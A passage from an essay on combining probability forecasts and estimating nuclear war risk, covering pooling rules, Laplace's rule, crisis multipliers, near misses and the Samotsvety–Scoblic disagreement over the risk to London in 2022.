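A theorem by Neyman and Roughgarden changed Sevilla's mind. They looked for the factor that does best in the worst case, assuming that each extra forecaster adds less new information than the one before. As the number of forecasters grows, this factor approaches √3 (about 1.73). It comes from theory rather than being fitted to the data, and it did about as well on Metaculus as the best factor chosen in hindsight. Starting from the site's base rate of 36% instead of 50% did better still, although the 36% came from the same questions. Neyman cautioned that the theorem was about estimating quantities, not probabilities, and that the factor should ultimately come from experience.

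The March forecasters stuck with the plain formula because they hadn't fully understood Sevilla's newer method and thought it more at risk of overfitting. This was probably wise. Extremizing October's 5.3% with a factor of 1.5 gives 1.3% if the forecast is pushed away from 50%, but 12% if it is pushed away from a base rate of 1%. No one can say with much confidence which starting point is right for an event that has never happened.

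### When one forecaster may simply be right

*Average probabilities, not log odds* also makes a more basic objection. If one of several experts has taken everything into account and you can't tell which, your probability should be the average of theirs, just as it would be if you were about to pick one at random and believe them. Log odds also have no lower limit, so a single unreliable source can pull the combined forecast arbitrarily close to zero.

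The geometric mean can produce inconsistent answers as well. Suppose exactly one of A, B and C will happen. Each of three experts gives 50% to a different one and 25% to the other two. The geometric mean of odds is 32.5% for each event, and the three add up to 97.5%. (One can rescale them to 100%, but then the probability of A depends on whether anyone asked about B and C.)

A commenter replied with the example of a lottery in which nine people say a ticket has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning and one says 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, which would lead anyone who trusts it to buy a lot of tickets. Another commenter simulated experts who watch the same situation develop but stop watching at different times. Those who stop later know more and tend to give more extreme forecasts, and averaging log odds did better.

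In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) work out which assumptions make each rule exact. Averaging probabilities is correct when one of several alternatives applies and nobody knows which. Multiplying the odds is correct when the forecasters start from even odds and have independent evidence; other starting points need a correction. Taking the geometric mean of the odds is correct when the forecasters are repeating the same evidence. For forecasts of 30% and 80%, these rules give 55%, 63% and 57%.

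No formula can determine from the numbers alone which case applies. The philosopher Toby Ord showed this with a game in which three players are each dealt one of three cards, a jack, a queen and a king, and the highest card wins. Two players look at their own cards, and each says that the third player has a 50% chance of winning. Either of them would have said 0% if they had the king, so the third player must have it and is certain to win, but every kind of average of the two forecasts gives 50%.

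Samotsvety's forecasters had mostly read the same news, which favours the geometric mean. But people who read the same news and still differ by a factor of 369 in odds presumably have different theories of how Vladimir Putin makes decisions, and perhaps one of those theories is right. That favours the arithmetic mean. For London, multiplying each of the seven forecasters' steps and taking the arithmetic mean of the results gives 0.27%, fourteen times the published 0.019%. Using March's figures for failing to escape and for dying, this raises the expected loss from staying from about 16 hours of life to more than nine days. Someone who could reasonably stay at the lower figure could reasonably leave for a month or more at the higher one. Almost all of the increase comes from one forecaster, who was also one of the three to pass Keys's checks.

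### Pools, markets and the 30% claim

The way forecasts are combined can also distort comparisons between groups of people. A popular claim holds that superforecasters beat US intelligence analysts, who had access to classified information, by 30%. It appeared in a Washington Post column in 2013, and people usually support it with a later study by Seth Goldstein and colleagues, which compared the two sides on 139 questions. technicalities, Yagudin and Arb (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, went back to that study. (The first name is Leech's username.)

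The Good Judgment Project had scored 0.15 and the analysts 0.23, a gap of 34.7%. But the analysts had traded in a prediction market, while the project had used a prediction pool and its most accurate formula for combining forecasts. The formula took recent forecasts, gave more weight to people with good records and test results, averaged the log odds, and extremized the result. When the project's forecasters traded in their own market, they did about as well as the analysts. A simple average of their forecasts did notably worse. Leech and Yagudin later estimated that the project's advantage in a fair comparison was 10%, which was not statistically significant.

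Yagudin concluded more generally that markets seemed notably worse than cleverly combined pools of forecasts, at least when few people were trading. A market price changes only when somebody trades, so on a neglected question it may reflect one person's opinion from some weeks ago.

A commenter, Tim Oliver, objected that the study wasn't about superforecasters. The pool contained thousands of regular forecasters and only a few dozen superforecasters. Yagudin at first defended the label, citing a 2017 paper by the project's researchers that described the result that way. Oliver replied that the paper was mistaken and asked whether anyone had checked with Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project. Arb emailed the company, which confirmed that Oliver was right. The review now credits the project's "best-performing aggregation method".

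Oliver also asked how Yagudin knew that the formula explained the gap, when the project's forecasters had also been paid in gift cards and analysts may trust secret information too much. Yagudin answered that the project's market and pool drew on more or less the same kind of people, so the difference between them came mostly from the method. A better method would probably have helped the analysts too. He accepted that the evidence supported little more than the claim that the formula "likely partly" explained the gap.

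Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, both of Good Judgment, agreed in a published response that no data directly compared superforecasters with the analysts, but stood by the 34.7% as a result for the company's methods. They also pointed to the following year, when superforecasters had their own market and it did about as well as the project's best formula. This evidence is indirect and comes from different questions, but it counts against blaming the market format for most of the gap, because it suggests that a market with good enough traders could keep up with the pool.

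Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues analysed that year in detail in *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024). On 136 questions, the superforecasters scored 0.156 in a pool and 0.173 in a market. Regular forecasters, in crowds three times as large, scored 0.203 and 0.215. On this scale, always forecasting 50% scores 0.5. The difference between superforecasters and regular forecasters was statistically significant, but the difference between pools and markets was not. Averaging log odds instead of probabilities made no difference to the superforecasters' pool.

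The markets in this comparison used an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy or sell at a price that moves with each trade. In an earlier randomized experiment, Atanasov and colleagues had found that such markets beat ones where traders must find each other, especially on questions that attracted few traders. This supports Yagudin's suspicion of thin markets and suggests that an automated market maker can improve them. An unweighted average of the superforecasters' answers scored 15% better than the larger crowd's answers combined using the project's full weighting and extremizing.

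## Estimating the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened

Researchers could compare pools with markets because they knew how the questions had turned out. They can't do this for a nuclear war between Russia and NATO because there has never been one. Its base rate is therefore zero, which clearly understates the risk. Forecasters need a small but nonzero starting estimate, and they often get one from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century.

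### Laplace's rule

If something has not happened in n years, Laplace's rule gives it a probability of 1/(n + 2) in the next year. In a model attached to Samotsvety's March 2022 forecast, Sempere dated Russia's nuclear weapons from 1953. That made 69 quiet years and a risk of 1/71, which is 1.4% a year or 0.12% a month. He then halved the result, noting that Laplace "tends to overestimate stuff", and arrived at 0.06% a month, close to the group's 0.067%. (The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, but starting there only lowers the annual figure to 1.3%.)

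The overestimate comes from the rule's starting assumption, which is that every yearly probability p from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. The chance of n quiet years in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so each quiet year shifts weight towards low values of p. The average of p after n quiet years is

∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp / ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2), with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

This is a strange starting point for estimating the chance of nuclear war, because it implies a 50% chance of war in the first year and only a 1-in-70 chance of getting through all 69 years without one.

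A commenter, Pablo, suggested taking the odds you would give if you knew no history and adding them to Laplace's. If you would have said 20 to 1 against war in a given year, Laplace's 70 to 1 becomes 90 to 1. Another commenter found it "deeply weird" to add odds. Yagudin replied that this suspicion was right, but that one can add the parameters of a Beta distribution, which is what Pablo's idea amounts to.

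A Beta distribution describes uncertainty about a probability using two numbers, a and b, and its average is a/(a + b). A year with the event adds 1 to a, and a year without it adds 1 to b. Laplace's rule starts at Beta(1, 1) and becomes Beta(1, 70) after 69 quiet years, with an average of 1/71. Pablo's 20 to 1 corresponds to Beta(1, 20), which becomes Beta(1, 89), with an average of 1/90, or odds of 89 to 1 against. Pablo's sum is one too high because Laplace's 70 already includes a 1 from Beta(1, 1). Starting from Beta(1, 20), the chance of 69 quiet years was 20/89, or 22%, which is much easier to believe.

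The correction lowers the annual risk only from 1.4% to 1.1%, but someone who starts with a Beta(1, 1000) prior ends up below 0.1%, and the historical record gives little evidence about who is right. The chance of 70 years of peace is 49% if the annual risk is 1%, and 93% if it is 0.1%. So the peace we have seen is less than twice as likely under the lower figure, even though the risk is ten times lower.

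### How much a crisis can raise the risk

These figures are averages over ordinary and dangerous years, and March 2022 was clearly dangerous. One commenter complained that the group's monthly estimate looked like the risk in a normal month, and guessed that the true risk was ten or even a hundred times higher.

Yagudin answered that anyone who thinks a crisis has made war a hundred times as likely should have given that crisis less than a 1% chance of happening. To see why, let c be the earlier probability of the crisis. The earlier probability of war has to cover both possibilities:

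P(war) = c × P(war given crisis) + (1 − c) × P(war given no crisis).

The last term can't be negative, so P(war given crisis) is at most P(war)/c. The crisis can therefore multiply the risk by at most 1/c. Yagudin thought Russia's past conduct alone should have led a reasonable forecaster to give a serious worsening in Ukraine more than a 10% chance, which means the risk rose less than tenfold.

Yagudin's example of the forecaster who might go from 10% to 30% is based on the same reasoning. The reasoning doesn't limit how far a forecast can fall. If war can come only through a crisis and a year passes without one, the risk for that year falls to zero, however likely the calm was.

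The argument changed some minds. The commenter called it a good one and gave up the hundredfold estimate, though not the tenfold one. Lifland had thought there was a 25% chance that the group's estimate was at least ten times too low, including a 5% chance that it was a hundred times too low. Someone pointed out that these doubts should have changed his estimate itself, because 0.75 + 0.20 × 10 + 0.05 × 100 is 7.75. Citing Yagudin's limit, Lifland cut the two chances to about 10% and 0.5%, and decided that his estimate should roughly double. (The same sum gives 2.35.)

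The group also offered to bet $15,000 against $1,000 that the hundredfold figure, a 6.7% chance of a nuclear exchange within a month, was wrong. Because nobody expects to collect winnings after a nuclear war, the person who doubts there will be one pays first and is repaid with interest if it doesn't happen. The commenter declined because they had meant a hundredfold only as an upper bound, and asked about a bet on tenfold instead.

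The commenter's main objection was that nuclear risk is not spread evenly over time. If there is a winter storm around the airport, you estimate your chance of a cancelled flight from flights during storms, not from all flights. The commenter therefore thought the right comparison was with the Cuban missile crisis, the fall of the Soviet Union and perhaps half a dozen similar episodes. The group thought the situation was much milder, and closer to Russia's invasions of Georgia and Crimea or the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

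Yagudin's limit holds even when risk is concentrated in crises, and a crisis reaches it exactly when all the danger lies in crises like it. But the limit is easy to misapply, because c and the risk must refer to the same length of time. If one year in ten contains a month-long crisis, only one month in 120 is a crisis month, and the risk in that month could be 120 times the monthly average. Yagudin's 10% seems to have been a probability over a year or so. If so, it limits the year's risk to ten times the normal level. The risk in the most dangerous month could still be well above that, so a tenfold limit for March is safe only if the danger was spread across a long war.

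The actual multiplier can also be lower than this limit. It equals the chance that a nuclear war, if one happened, would start from a crisis like this one, divided by c. A blog post quoted in the thread put that chance at about a third, arguing that a more direct conflict, such as one over a Russian claim to Estonia, was a more likely route to nuclear war. If c is 10%, the risk would rise a little more than threefold. A reader disagreed and said a proxy war may be unusually dangerous because neither side knows what the other will tolerate.

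In October, Sempere applied this kind of reasoning to the group's own forecasts. A good forecast should be a martingale, meaning its expected future value equals its present one. The group's monthly risk for London appeared to have risen fivefold since March, which should have had at most a 20% chance of happening. Sempere took this as a sign that the forecasts had left too little room for surprises. Colleagues replied that the March forecast had covered only March, and that they might be living in one of the worst 10–20% of scenarios. Most of the rise turned out to come from the group's calculation error.

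### Near misses

In March 2022, India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan, and a commenter called it a reminder of how real the threat from accidents is. Yagudin replied that people should also consider that the accident did not lead to a catastrophe. He and Sempere had calculated that the eighth such incident should make someone feel only about 1% more doomed.

The calculation below is a reconstruction from Laplace's rule, and it agrees with his figure. Suppose that n of the last T years had an incident, and that none led to catastrophe. The chance of an incident next year is (n + 1)/(T + 2). The chance that it turns into a catastrophe is 1/(n + 2). Multiplying them gives the annual risk:

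R(n) = (n + 1) / [(n + 2)(T + 2)].

The n-th harmless incident therefore changes the risk by a factor of

R(n)/R(n − 1) = (n + 1)² / [n(n + 2)] = 1 + 1/[n(n + 2)].

The first harmless incident raises the estimated chance of a catastrophe by 33%, the second by 12.5% and the eighth by 1.25%. Each incident suggests that incidents are more common than expected, but its harmless ending suggests that they are less dangerous, and the two effects nearly cancel. Harmless incidents can never more than double the original estimate, however many there are.

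*Catastrophes in high risk years become less likely...* (Grilo, 2024) sets out the same model and adds that a long series of near misses is evidence that each one was unlikely to end in disaster. Getting through twenty without a disaster is about 375,000 times as likely if the chance of disaster was 5% each time as if it was 50%.

A commenter on Scoblic's review applied the two steps to a list of 16 nuclear close calls since 1953. The commenter estimated a 24% chance of another close call in a given year and a chance of just under 6% that it would end in a detonation, which makes the annual risk 1.4%. Laplace's rule gives almost exactly the same figure without using the close calls. The commenter thought the true figure could be ten times lower, since early warning systems have improved and their operators have seen many false alarms.

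The model's weakness is that it treats all incidents alike. Luisa Rodríguez, who reviewed the evidence on nuclear risk for the research group Rethink Priorities in 2019, describes two very different ones. In 1960, an early warning system reported a Russian missile launch with "99.9% certainty", but it had detected the moon rising. In 1961, a bomber broke apart over North Carolina, and one of its two bombs went through three of its four arming steps. Rodríguez noticed that many false alarms ended when officers found no other evidence of an attack. She took this as very weak evidence that the safeguards work.

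The danger of a false alarm also depends on when it happens. A commenter recalled that Boris Yeltsin waited, with his nuclear briefcase open, while a weather rocket that looked like an American missile turned away from Russia. Relations with the West were warm at the time, so the incident is weak evidence of whether Putin would have waited as long in 2022.

### The exchange with Scoblic

Scoblic's estimate of the risk of dying in London was about fifteen times the group's. These are the steps behind the two figures:

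| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional war between Russia and NATO within a year | – | 5% |
| It turns nuclear | – | 25% |
| Nuclear exchange within a year | 0.80% | 1.25% |
| Nuclear exchange within a month | 0.067% | 0.10% |
| A nuclear weapon hits London | 18% | 65% |
| Failure to escape beforehand | 25% | 70% |
| Someone still in London dies | 78% | 78% |
| Risk of death within a month | 0.0024% | 0.037% |

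In their reply, Yagudin and Sempere attributed the gap to the misunderstanding about when people would leave London and to Rodríguez's estimate of the chance of a nuclear war between the United States and Russia, 0.38% a year. Scoblic had said he would raise that estimate to 0.65% because relations between the two countries had become less stable.

Rodríguez had averaged three estimates. A model of accidental war, built from past near misses, gave 0.9% a year, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. A 2015 survey of 50 national security experts gave 0.24%, and a set of superforecasts from 2018 gave 0.01%. She warned that their arithmetic mean, 0.38%, was "deceptively precise" and said she had used a simple average only because she lacked time. Yagudin and Sempere used the geometric mean of the odds instead and got 0.13%. They argued that starting from that figure would give a lower risk for 2022,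 perhaps by a factor of 1.5 to 3.

This part of their reply is weaker than it looks. The lower average depends heavily on the superforecasters' 0.01%; without it, the geometric mean is 0.46%. More importantly, Scoblic's final figure didn't use Rodríguez's estimate. He got 1.25% by multiplying the 5% chance of a conventional war by the 25% chance that it would turn nuclear, so a new average would affect his figure only if it changed his mind about those two probabilities.

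Scoblic also answered the group's reasons for going below 0.38% well. The March post had credited "new de-escalation methods" since the Cold War, but linked to an article about the Washington-Moscow hotline, which dates from 1963. It had also mentioned lessons from close calls. Scoblic pointed out that historians are still discovering what happened in some of them, and that the lessons only help if Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin have learned them.

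Apart from the disagreement about escaping, most of the difference is in the chance that London is hit, where Scoblic's estimate was 3.6 times the group's. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) also concluded that the two sides were close on the risk of a small nuclear exchange but disagreed strongly on whether it would grow.

Scoblic thought that giving 18% meant taking a very confident position on one of the oldest open questions in nuclear strategy, whether anyone can control a nuclear war once it has started. He said that 50% would be reasonable given how little evidence there is, and went up to 65%, partly because military exercises tend to end badly. The reply was that the answer to a hard question doesn't have to be near 50%. If the possible outcomes are an isolated accident, a war contained in Ukraine, a war contained in Europe and a strike on somewhere like London, then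 someone who knew nothing would give each 25%. Both governments would also badly want to avoid a strike on London, since it would probably lead to a strike on Moscow.

Scoblic asked why there should be four outcomes. One could split containment into a single battlefield, a region, the whole of Ukraine, and Ukraine with its neighbours, and make a strike on London look as unlikely as one liked. He was right, but the same objection applies to 50%, which comes from dividing the possibilities into "London" and "not London". Ignorance alone doesn't justify either number. The useful part of the argument was about incentives. Scoblic pointed out that each side may want to launch first to save its weapons from destruction on the ground, even though both would prefer peace.

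They also disagreed about whether probabilities apply to nuclear war at all. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure from past experience, from uncertainty, which they can't. Scoblic considered nuclear war close to a textbook case of uncertainty. Yagudin and Sempere thought one could simply start with Laplace's rule. Scoblic was open to that but asked whether anyone had tested such methods on rare events, which is a fair question because a rule can produce a number for any event, whether or not the number is accurate.

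He conceded that the geometric mean would lower his estimate of the chance of nuclear war "a bit", and that he hadn't studied Rodríguez's analysis in detail. He didn't change his view on escalation. But he wasn't leaving his home, a few blocks from the White House, and said he would happily attend a conference in London, because he expected a conventional war to come first.

Three months later, Scoblic and Mandel (2022) published a new estimate on CNN's website. They put the chance of NATO and Russian troops fighting at 5%, the chance that Russia would then use tactical nuclear weapons at 95%, and the chance of escalation to NATO cities at 50%, for a combined chance of 2.4%. Scoblic's March figures imply 0.8% a year for London alone. The increase comes from the middle step, which was 25% in March and which Scoblic and Mandel deliberately set near the worst case. They explicitly chose 50%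 for the last step because they did not know the answer. The exercise helps identify where leaders can still prevent a war, since NATO decides whether to send troops, but the combined chance depends largely on how pessimistic one chooses to be about a single step.

### What a quiet outcome can show

By October 2022, some of Samotsvety's forecasters were uncomfortable with their own methods. One wrote that carefully constructed base rates applied less well to this situation, and cited a Good Judgment Open rule of thumb against going below 5% when a decision depends on one person, because outsiders don't know that person's constraints and incentives. Three of the seven forecasters still went below 5% for the coming month. Another recalled that superforecasters had underestimated the chance of the invasion of Ukraine because they gave too much weight to certain base rates and too little to Putin's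 appetite for risk. Sempere regretted dismissing a former senior US official who gave a 20% chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons by the end of the year.

Russia did not use one that year or the next, but this is only weak evidence that the official was wrong. The official's estimate implied an 80% chance of non-use, and someone who had said 2% would have implied 98%, so the outcome favours the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.2. The group's forecasts for the following year ran from 0.5% to 42%, and non-use favours the lowest over the highest by a factor of 1.7. It provides almost no evidence for choosing between the group's 0.067% a month and Scoblic's 0.10%. *Ukraine Post 8*, a 2022 essay on the same forecasts, concludes that scoring rules and bets are essentially useless here and that "saying 'I was right' is meaningless", although one can look back and judge the reasoning.

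Forecasters can at least compare their estimates with other people's. Another project that March, *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35%. That is between Scoblic's estimate and the group's, whose March figures imply a 0.14% chance per year of a strike on London. But the project's forecasters considered an accident or a false alarm the most likely route to nuclear escalation, whereas Scoblic was 95% sure that conventional fighting would come first. Forecasters with similar estimates can therefore have very different ideas of how a war would start and what warning people would get.

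Later studies have brought in more people and asked about longer periods. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons will kill at least 10 million people by 2045, and how particular policies would change it. Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* covers a 2022 tournament in which 169 forecasters estimated the risk of nuclear catastrophe and extinction. The organisers also asked about nuclear use that kills more than 1,000 people by 2024 or 2030, and about the spread of nuclear weapons, so some of the answers can be checked much sooner. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes a pilot study that examines how far skilled forecasters and nuclear experts agree and uses their disagreement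 as a rough measure of uncertainty. This measure will understate the uncertainty if they all make the same mistake, as many forecasters did before the invasion.
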